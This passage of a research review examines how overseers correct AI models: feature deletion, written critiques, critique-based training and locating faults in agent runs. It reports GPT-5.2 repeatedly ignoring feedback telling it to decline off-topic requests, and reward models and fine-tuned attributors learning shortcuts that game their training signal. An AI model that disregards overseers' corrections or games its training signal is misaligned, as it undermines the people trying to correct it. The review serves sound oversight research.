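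The fix also depends on the dictionary containing the right features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its size to see what happens when features are missing. Worst-group accuracy with SHIFT was then 48.6 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 57.1. This is the same problem as the unlisted foot shapes, and it probably explains why retraining on biased data worked for Marks and colleagues but not reliably for Enouen and Galhotra. Retraining is safe only if the overseer has switched off nearly everything that carries the cue, because otherwise the classifier relearns the cue from whatever is left.

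Muhamed and colleagues' remedy is a specialised dictionary. They used five biographies to search for similar text, then trained the general dictionary further on the results. For the small dictionary, this raised worst-group accuracy from 48.6 to 78.8 per cent, and to 88.5 with retraining. For the full-sized dictionary, accuracy rose from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent, but with retraining the specialisation made almost no difference (89.0 against 89.5).

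The 12.5-point gap may overstate the specialised dictionary's advantage over the general one, because some of it may come from how the features to switch off were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues chose them using labels from balanced data, not human judgement, but their figures for the general dictionary are identical to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgement.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran SHIFT on the same task with two much larger models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In concept bottleneck probing, the classifier's only inputs are measures of how closely the model's internal state resembles each concept on a list.

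| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT did much worse on the Gemma models than on Pythia. It removed the gender signal in the 2-billion-parameter model almost completely (51.6 per cent, where 50 is ideal), but accuracy on profession was only 72.8 per cent. The classifier had stopped relying on gender but had not learned to rely on profession, which is the second of the two ways Enouen and Galhotra expect deletion to fail. Retraining fixed this problem. Concept bottleneck probing did about as well on the larger model without anyone inspecting features, so SHIFT's advantage over simpler methods on this task is unclear.

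Finding the features is getting faster. Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, picks them by fitting a simple regression to the features at one layer. On the larger Gemma model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, with similar accuracy. It also left slightly fewer features for a person to judge, 59 instead of 71. Neither running time includes the time people spent interpreting the features, which is likely to be most of the total time.

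### When the unwanted concept was useful

A concept can carry information that a model needs even if the model detects it unreliably. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with the robots' knees, which the model detected no better than chance. A developer might decide that having knees should never count against a robot being of a given type, since both types have them. This rule is reasonable but wrong, and imposing it forced the weight on knees to zero. Before any corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it no longer used a score that was mostly noise. But it also could not use the overseer's corrections to knees, which helped more than those to any other concept. Correcting all the concepts therefore raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model, which ended up more accurate.

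Removing concepts can also move errors from one group to another. In a test on CelebA where a language model judged the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the classifier will be used.

Like CRAYON's neuron pruning, CBDebug does not account for concepts that are spurious for one class but relevant for another, which Enouen and Galhotra list as a limitation.

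The difficulty is probably greater for language models that reason in writing. The SHIFT tests above involve choosing between two professions, where gender fairly obviously shouldn't matter. In the pens question, an overseer might want to switch off the model's recall of the answer, 27. But the model presumably also relies on recall to know that 12 × 3 is 36. The overseer would have to find a feature for recalling this particular answer that is separate from the features for recalling arithmetic, and there may not be one.

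## How much does a written critique correct?

An overseer who suspects that the model recalled the answer to the pens question may have no feature to switch off. The overseer can still write, "You seem to have remembered 27. Work it out from the prices." A written critique can also point out omissions, such as the drug interaction that the chatbot left out. It can therefore address more kinds of faults than the other kinds of feedback can, if the overseer can put the fault into words.

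Feedback can be used to repair one answer in a conversation or to change the model through training, and these uses need separate tests. Language models or programs supplied the feedback in nearly all the research below, and people wrote it in only two older studies.

### A critique is worth what the critic knows

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models repair their own answers. Each model got up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after every failure. For comparison, it also made five independent attempts without seeing its earlier answers or any feedback. One set of tasks tests reasoning in specialist domains, with each answer graded against a rubric. The table shows the share of criteria failed in the first attempt that the model met in its best later attempt, pooled over five models with 30 tasks each.

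| What the model saw when it tried again | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Critiques from language models that hadn't seen the rubric helped no more than another try. Greater ability can't explain why critics that had seen it succeeded, because two of the models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, repaired 77 and 76 per cent of the failed criteria when they critiqued their own answers using the rubric.

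When the critic had the rubric, it also gave these two models direct instructions instead of probing questions. The other three models got probing questions in both cases, and their repair rates still averaged 72 per cent with the rubric and 39 per cent without it.

Some criteria would have been very hard to guess. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires a refusal that states the user's gender as the reason. An experienced coach reading the answer might never think to ask for that. So the 73.8 per cent partly measures how well models meet a requirement once told about it.

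A human overseer's equivalent of the rubric is knowing what the answer is for and which mistakes would matter. Without this knowledge, a skilled reader may write a sensible critique that overlooks the important mistakes. An overseer who has it could write it down once as a rubric for critics to use on many answers, much as the step-by-step rubrics described earlier guided training on maths problems.

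Even informed critiques usually left the task unfinished, because an answer had to meet every criterion. With these critiques, models fully solved 27 to 50 per cent of tasks within five attempts, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 13 per cent for independent attempts. If each failed criterion had an independent 73.8 per cent chance of being fixed, a model that had failed three would fix all three only 40 per cent of the time.

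### Fixes that miss the point or break something else

Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. It classified 44 per cent as addressing all of the feedback, 34 per cent as addressing some and 22 per cent as addressing none. A second model, Claude Sonnet, gave the same label in 80 per cent of a sample, but no people checked the labels.

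On programming tasks, 48 per cent of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash, a small coding model, were identical to the previous attempt. In one case, the feedback showed that a test was calling a function by a name the model hadn't used. The model's fourth attempt mentioned the mismatch but kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 got the same feedback, renamed its function and passed on the second attempt.

A revision that addressed all the feedback could still fail by breaking something that had been right. In one task, GPT-5.2 reviewed material for a podcast under 18 requirements and critiqued its own work. Its first attempt failed four of the requirements.

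| Requirement | Attempt 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag damaging generalisations about groups | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Flag discriminatory interview questions | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't rewrite seriously unethical content | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Use the three agreed status labels | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model met each requirement at least twice but never met all of them together. Failing a criterion that was previously met can matter even when it is rare. The five models' best attempts after informed critiques failed only 2.1 per cent of the criteria met at first. But if an answer starts with 14 criteria met, as this one did, and each has an independent 2.1 per cent chance of failing, at least one will fail about a quarter of the time.

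Critics could reduce this risk by also saying what should stay the same, as in the successful critique from the AIME example near the start.

### When a bare "failed" is enough

On programming tasks, some models needed much less help. The next table shows what percentage of 40 HumanEval Pro tasks each model solved within five attempts. In the last column, the feedback included at most two failed tests, usually with the expected and actual outputs.

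| Model | Independent attempts | "Failed" only | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Telling Sonnet only that it had failed raised the share of tasks it solved by 26 points on this set of programming tasks and by 17 points on a second set. Gemini gained 8 to 10 points, and the other two models gained little or nothing. On the domain-reasoning tasks, the same feedback raised the share solved by only 1 point on average.

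A programming problem specifies what the code must do, so a capable model that learns its code is wrong can look for the bug itself. In the domain-reasoning tasks, the verdict doesn't show which of many criteria the answer missed. Yen and colleagues therefore suggest that feedback should focus on criteria the model wouldn't come up with by itself. The right amount of detail also depends on the model. Sonnet and Qwen3 Coder Flash scored within 4 points of each other without feedback, but were 52 points apart once they could see the failed tests.

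### Criticising the steps, and keeping the record

A critic can assess the whole answer or go through it step by step. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared the two approaches using models from the GPT-5.4 family, with the same critic for both. The results are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
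|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over five attempts, no critique | 89.9 | 88.9 | 41.7 |
| Critique of the answer | 86.4 | 80.0 | 37.9 |
| Critique of each step | 94.9 | 90.0 | 50.0 |

The model scored 8.5 to 12.1 points higher with step-level critiques than with answer-level ones. On the science questions, its score with answer-level critiques was below the 92.8 per cent it reached alone.

The comparison is suggestive but not strong. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 10-point gap on AIME is only three problems. For step-level critiques, the paper also reports the score from whichever number of rounds did best on the test itself. Its most dramatic claim, that critiques raised one model from 26.7 to 90.0 per cent on AIME, is hard to accept. A majority vote over five attempts could hardly have raised the same model from 26.7 to 88.9 per cent, so the unaided score probably came from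 a different set-up.

Critiques can also make a good model worse. With GLM-5.1 as critic, Nemotron-3-Super scored at most 61.1 per cent on the science questions, compared with a reported 79.2 per cent without a critic.

The model may also need its earlier attempts in full. When Yen and colleagues replaced them with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on medical questions, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on domain reasoning, but barely changed on programming and instruction-following.

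*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) compared full records of what had happened with bare scores in a different task. An AI agent, Claude Code, repeatedly rewrote the program that prompts another language model and processes its replies. Reading the full records raised the average result over ten domains only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.611. Safety improved from 0.754 to 0.781 in the three domains that tested it. Judging by the paper's figures, accuracy in the other seven didn't change. Those seven mostly have answers that a program can check, so the agent may already have got most of what it needed from the scores.

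### Problems that rewards never solved

Repaired answers can also help in training. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but if a critique leads to even one right answer, training can reinforce that answer.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a written critique corrects in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. After reinforcement learning with outcome labels, the model still failed all four attempts on 29 per cent of its training questions. They then gave it feedback on those failures and let it try again.

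| Feedback | Share of these questions it then solved |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique written by a model | 55.4% |

Feedback that gave the verdict and the right answer worked no better than feedback that gave the verdict alone. Step-by-step critiques worked far better, although only 60 per cent of them counted as valid.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the difference. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each, and only one sequence is right. The number of attempts a solver may need is then roughly:

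- S^L if it only learns whether the whole solution is right
- S × L if a critique identifies the first wrong step
- L if the critique also supplies the right step

With ten steps and ten options at each, these come to 10 billion, 100 and 10. The argument uses a framework from *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which shows that learning from language can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards when the language carries information the reward lacks.

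However, this calculation assumes that critiques are always right. Also, most of the reduction in attempts comes from knowing where the error is, which a label on the first faulty step would show without a written critique. In this example, knowing the location cuts the number of attempts by a factor of 100 million, and knowing what the correct step is cuts it by a further factor of ten.

Zhang and colleagues built the idea into a training method, Critique-GRPO. When every attempt at a question fails, the model uses critiques to revise its attempts, and the method adds some of the revisions to the group, giving priority to correct ones. If one correct revision is added to eight failed attempts, the mean reward is 1/9. The revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11 (this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Training then makes the model more likely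 to produce the revision from the question alone, with extra weight on words to which the model gave low probability.

The table shows average accuracy over eight sets of reasoning problems, without any critique at test time. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Outcome labels, GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Outcome labels, improved GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
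| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" with the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Step-by-step critiques led to corrected answers on about eight times as many of the hard questions as the bare verdict did, but their lead after training was only 2 to 2.5 points. Counting the answers a critique corrects can therefore greatly overstate how much the model learns from it.

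How training used the revisions also mattered. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding critiques and a random revision to the improved GRPO raised the score by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions raised it by another 0.7. The extra weight on unlikely words added 3.1 points.

### Training on the revised answer

A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on its revised answers. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. A language model summarised Reddit posts, people wrote critiques of the summaries, and the model produced several revisions of each. The researchers kept the revision that best incorporated the feedback and trained the model to write it from the post alone. This worked better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries.

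Later comparisons have been less favourable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.2 per cent after fine-tuning on its correct revisions, compared with 41.2 per cent after GRPO without critiques.

Song and colleagues point out one weakness. Fine-tuning of this kind gives every right revision a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from revisions that fail. Their own method, whose results on logic puzzles appeared earlier, weights a revision by

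reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts is right, so their average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives a right revision +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the revisions instead. If the critiques made all four revisions right, each would then get 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

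The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. With critiques, accuracy on MATH-500 was 54.8 per cent, against 52.6 for reinforcement learning on rewards alone. With a different training set, it was 59.8 against 55.8. On a story-writing test, the average score rose from 6.8 to 8.8 out of 10. Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the model being trained, wrote the critiques. Results were worse when the feedback said only whether the answer was correct, so both the content of the critique and the second attempt mattered.

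### Rereading the answer with the feedback in view

The model doesn't have to write a revision at all. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model rereads its original attempt with the feedback in view, and the training compares its probabilities with and without the feedback. Each possible next token gets the advantage

log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

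Suppose a model has written "12 × 3 = 32" in the pens question and the feedback is "12 × 3 is 36". With invented probabilities, the tokens that could follow the equals sign might look like this:

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.7 |
| 36 | 0.55 | 0.98 | +0.6 |

Training makes 36 more likely even though the model never wrote it in this attempt. Tokens whose probabilities don't change, such as the 12 and the 3, get an advantage of zero. One sentence of feedback thus becomes a separate correction for each token, without anyone marking the error.

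Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems. GRPO raised this to 41.2 per cent, and the researchers' method raised it to 48.8 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers it wrote while it could see the feedback gave 42.7 per cent. The researchers' method still beat GRPO when its token advantages were averaged into one number per attempt, so the feedback was useful even when training discarded the location of the error.

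This feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, one of the model's own correct solutions, with nothing written by a critic. In a shorter run, error messages and failed tests alone led to 39.9 per cent, correct solutions alone to 42.6, and both together to 48.3. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

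### Asking for the answer that earns praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, reverse the usual order. They place the feedback before the question and train the model to produce the answer that received it. At test time, they put praise in front of a new question. In theory, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

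original probability of the answer × chance that it would receive this feedback

For example, suppose a model's solution to the pens question is clean 50 per cent of the time, contains the two slips that cancel 10 per cent of the time, and is wrong the other 40 per cent. A reviewer would write "correct and clear" about 90 per cent of the clean solutions, 10 per cent of those with the two slips, and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Multiplying each solution's frequency by its chance of getting that comment gives 0.45, 0.01 and 0.008, so a model asked for a "correct and clear" solution would give a clean one 96 per cent of the time.

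With GPT-5-nano writing the feedback, this method averaged 38.7 per cent on five sets of maths problems, about the same as GRPO's 38.4. The model had clearly learned what the feedback meant, since it scored 68.5 per cent on MATH-500 after praise and 17.1 per cent after a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete.

In a smaller-scale comparison, casual feedback was nearly as useful as careful feedback. Training on comments in the style of an ordinary user raised the model's score from 27.0 per cent to 32.8, and training on comments in the style of a professional reviewer raised it to 35.3. If this holds for real users, whose comments take none of the overseer's time, careful reviews may not be worth the effort for this kind of training. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, and real users may be less consistent.

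Praise can have side effects. When the researchers asked for answers that would be called concise, the answers kept getting shorter during training, so the researchers had to remove comments about length.

Luo and colleagues also trained the model to write the feedback instead of the answer, and its average accuracy fell to 9.1 per cent, far below the untrained model's. Song and colleagues got good results from training a model to predict critiques, but they combined this with reinforcement learning on the answers, which may have kept the model practising the task itself.

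### Turning a critique into marks on the text

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) converts critiques into span annotations. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer, then uses it to list the answer's good and poor passages. A smaller model learns to do the same. During reinforcement learning, each token in a good passage gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor passage gets −1, and the rest get 0. In the pens solution, "32" and "5" would get −1.

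The table compares this with reinforcement learning that uses a single score for each answer. The programming figure is the average accuracy over four tests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Training | Programming | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Marked passages, no critique first | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Marked passages, critique first | 66.1 | 34.7 |

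Marking passages without first writing a critique did worse than giving a single score. The model is trained only on the numbers, so the critiques must have helped by improving the marks. Perhaps human annotators would also mark passages more accurately if they had to write down the fault first, although this experiment can't show that.

On general questions, the smaller model found only 22 per cent of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and fewer than half of its marks matched GPT-4o's. On programs, it found 71 per cent, and 84 per cent of its marks matched. On summaries, labelling about 70 per cent of the tokens gave worse results than labelling only the passages that mattered.

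### One sentence for many cases

The critiques so far each concern one answer, and their reach depends on what training makes of them. An overseer can also write a general rule. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) corrected text classifiers with rules written by people, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". The classifier first estimates whether the rule applies to a case, and then what the label should be if it does:

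new prediction = g × p_rule + (1 − g) × p_original

Here g is the probability that the rule applies, p_rule is the prediction with the rule, and p_original is the prediction without it. Suppose a two-star review praises the dessert, and the classifier gives it a 0.80 probability of being positive. If g is 0.95 and p_rule is 0.05, the new probability is 0.09. A review that doesn't mention stars should get a g close to 0 and keep its original prediction.

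One to seven rules raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on parts of a sentiment dataset. Fine-tuning could need as many as 100 labelled examples to match a small set of rules. Such a rule applies as broadly as a concept label, but it can also include conditions for when it applies. This could avoid the problem with CRAYON and CBDebug, where people could only accept or reject a concept for every class at once.

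Today's language models can read such rules in their instructions without special training, but they don't always follow them. In one task in Yen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had instructions to advise on side jobs and decline anything off-topic. When a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 argued that it hadn't, and the feedback said it should have declined. Over the next four attempts, it kept the argument and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions.

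## What if nobody can say where the fault is?

An overseer can only mark a fault they have found, and the shop owner whose quotes came out slightly low had not found one. Failures like this, where nobody can say where the fault is, have at least five causes, and the cause determines which kinds of feedback can still express the failure.

| Cause | Example | Feedback that can still express it |
|---|---|---|
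| Something is missing | An agent that should rebook a flight gives up and hands the customer to a human | Outcome label, per-example flag or written critique |
| The fault is spread over many steps | A solver rounds a little at every step | Outcome label or per-example flag. A concept label or critique, once someone notices the rounding |
| The fault is a tendency across many outputs | A chatbot recommends one brand of laptop slightly too often | A concept label on the brand, or a general written rule |
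| Nobody suspects the cue | An X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag | Outcome labels on images where the tag misleads |
| The cause never appears in the written reasoning | A solver recalls 27 and writes lines to fit | Outcome labels on altered questions. A concept label, if someone can find the feature |

The omissions that Wu and colleagues' annotators found in most long answers belong in the first row.

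Rounding can make an answer wrong even when every step is acceptable. Suppose a price of 100 pounds rises by 1.4 per cent a month, and the solver rounds to the nearest pound each time. It gets 101, then 102, and reaches 108 after eight months. Each line follows correctly from the one before, to the nearest pound, so an annotator who checks one line at a time has no wrong step to label. But the true price is 111.76 pounds.

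A tendency is invisible in any single answer. Suppose a fair chatbot would recommend a certain brand half the time, and this one does so 55 per cent of the time. In a sample of n answers, the share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

This is 5 points for 100 answers and 1.25 points for 1,600. An overseer can tell the bias from chance by counting 1,600 answers, but not by reading 100.

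People who give feedback on a model's written reasoning can judge only what the model writes, and training on their feedback can change that text without changing the computation that produces the answer.

### Can explanations reveal a cue nobody suspects?

Flagging exceptions, as on Waterbirds, works best when someone already knows the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a cue they don't know about. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class. They counted a classifier as defective if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent.

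Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they were unreliable for the blur. They also highlighted the tag for defect-free classifiers that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a defect.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. On these images, the maps from defective and sound classifiers had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four mapping methods, which is roughly weak on the researchers' scale. So the maps differed, but a person inspecting one classifier has no sound copy to compare it with.

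The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Defective, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
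| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores trusted the defective classifier a little less than the sound one, but no group rejected it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a named concept, so someone first has to think to test the tag.

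*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. A hospital could also collect outcome labels on X-rays from elsewhere. A fall in accuracy on those X-rays would show that something was wrong, though it wouldn't identify the tag.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Language models can often correct an error that they failed to find. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting separately. They collected 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2, a Google language model, to five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four of the tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. Five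 language models then had to identify the first mistake or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 per cent correct.

PaLM 2 then tried to repair its own solutions. The researchers removed everything from the first mistake onwards, had the model write a different step there, and let it continue. For comparison, they did the same from a random step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

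| Task | Restart at the first mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Telling the model where its mistake was, but not what it was, added 7 to 24 points. However, up to 11 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong after the corrections. In a simulation, corrections did more good than harm on most tasks once about 60 to 70 per cent of the locations given to the model were accurate.

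GPT-4's score is now out of date, at least for maths. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) still found that models struggled to locate errors even when given a correct solution. More recent scores come from ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports 79.4 for GPT-5.4 and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, without special training.

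### Which step made the task fail?

Errors are harder to locate when models act as well as reason. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, and a multi-agent system divides a task among several agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems. For each failure, three experts named the agent most responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations.

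GPT-4o then did the same task. Its best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Its best method for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11.6 per cent for picking a step at random. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step was close to zero.

The totals for each agent were more useful than the individual judgments. In the one hand-built system, all three methods tested correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer could use this to decide which part to improve, although a method biased toward blaming that agent would also have been right.

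Scores are higher on later tests. One of them, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Another test, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports how often language models found the exact step at fault.

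| Test | Language model | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, 311 runs of a text-game agent | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% |
| | o3 | 56.3% |
| AFTraj, 108 inserted errors | GPT-4.1 | 48.1% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% |
| AFTraj, 55 natural failures | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% |

Inserted errors can be unnaturally easy to spot. A simple classifier that read each step without seeing the task or the other steps found all 311 errors in the text-game runs. A similar classifier found only 20 per cent of AFTraj's natural failures. The language models probably weren't relying on the wording, since rephrasing the faulty step barely changed the scores of the two models Xu and Gao tested this way.

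Models fine-tuned on the text-game labels learned a shortcut. Their accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent, largely because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed each failed run to look for an action after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures contained one. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Researchers conventionally label that stopping point as the fault, so a rule that always picks the last step and ignores the rest of the run was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time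 on their data. On the failures with a verified decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

In long programming tasks, by contrast, *CoLFA* (2026) found that the decisive error tends to come early, far from the final output. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a fault from the first visible deviation and the later symptoms, any of which an overseer might mark. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several valid explanations of one failure instead of assuming a single correct one.

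Identifying the kind of fault is much easier than finding the exact step where it occurred. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around an agent, inserted a known fault into each of 1,354 runs. A supervising model's suggestions included the right kind of fault 98.7 per cent of the time, and its first suggestion was right 62.0 per cent of the time. It identified the exact step only 36.9 per cent of the time.

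When the fault was a deleted edit that the task depended on, the supervising model named the exact step in only 4.4 per cent of cases but came within one step in 87.8 per cent. A missing step has no number of its own, so a written critique such as "you never changed the file" would describe this fault better than a step label.

An overseer can also flag a failed run without locating the fault. Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by comparing the agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run scored higher about 79 per cent of the time. Asking another language model whether the run had failed did no better than chance.

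### Locating a fault by counting

We can use many coarse labels to locate a fault that nobody has found by reading. We treat each solution as a bag of steps and assume that the solution is bad if any step is bad. For example, a model might work out the prices of orders while the overseer checks only the totals.

| Order | Steps in the solution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply, discount | Right |
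| 2 | Multiply, delivery | Right |
| 3 | Multiply, discount, tax | Wrong |
| 4 | Delivery, tax | Wrong |

Orders 1 and 2 rule out multiplication, discounts and delivery, so the fault in order 3 must be in the tax step. Order 4 fits this too. The overseer has found the fault without reading any of the working.

An overseer who chooses the problems can find the faulty type of step with few outcome labels. If exactly one of 16 types always fails, four labels are enough, because each new problem can include half of the remaining candidates, and its label then rules out half of them.

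Real models fail only some of the time, so the overseer has to compare rates. If steps fail independently, the chance of a correct total is the product of the chances that each step is correct. Suppose 90 per cent of totals are correct for orders with multiplication and a discount, and 45 per cent are correct when tax is added. The tax step is then correct 50 per cent of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.90). With 100 orders of each kind, the standard error of this estimate is about 6 percentage points.

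The bag can hold items other than steps. An overseer who suspects an omission can add "didn't check for drug interactions" to the list and see whether it is more common in bad answers. This works only if someone thinks of the item and the answers vary in which items they contain. If tax and delivery always appeared together on orders, an overseer couldn't tell from any number of totals which of the two was at fault.

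### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Ordinary solutions don't come with a list of step types, so a reward model has to learn which lines resemble each other. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose LCA, a method for learning this from outcome labels. After each line, the reward model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. LCA combines these probabilities into one for the whole solution and compares it with the outcome label during training.

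The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest probability, since one bad step makes the solution bad. When the researchers tried this, the reward model learned to give probabilities near zero until the last line. By then it could see the whole solution, so it could predict the outcome without judging the earlier lines. LCA therefore uses a weighted average:

p = Σ_t w_t × p_t

w_t = e^(p_t ÷ α) ÷ Σ_j e^(p_j ÷ α)

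Here p_t is the probability after line t, and lines with higher probabilities get more weight. The result is close to the highest probability when α is small and close to a plain average when α is large. Suppose a four-line solution has an error in line 3 and a wrong answer.

| Probabilities after lines 1 to 4 | Highest | Weighted average, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 (error detected at line 3) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
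| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 (error detected only at the end) | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Because the answer is wrong, training favours a higher combined probability. Both rows have the same highest value, but the weighted average is higher in the row that detects the error at line 3. Giving every line 0.9 would raise the average further, but similar first lines also appear in solutions with right answers, where training penalises high probabilities.

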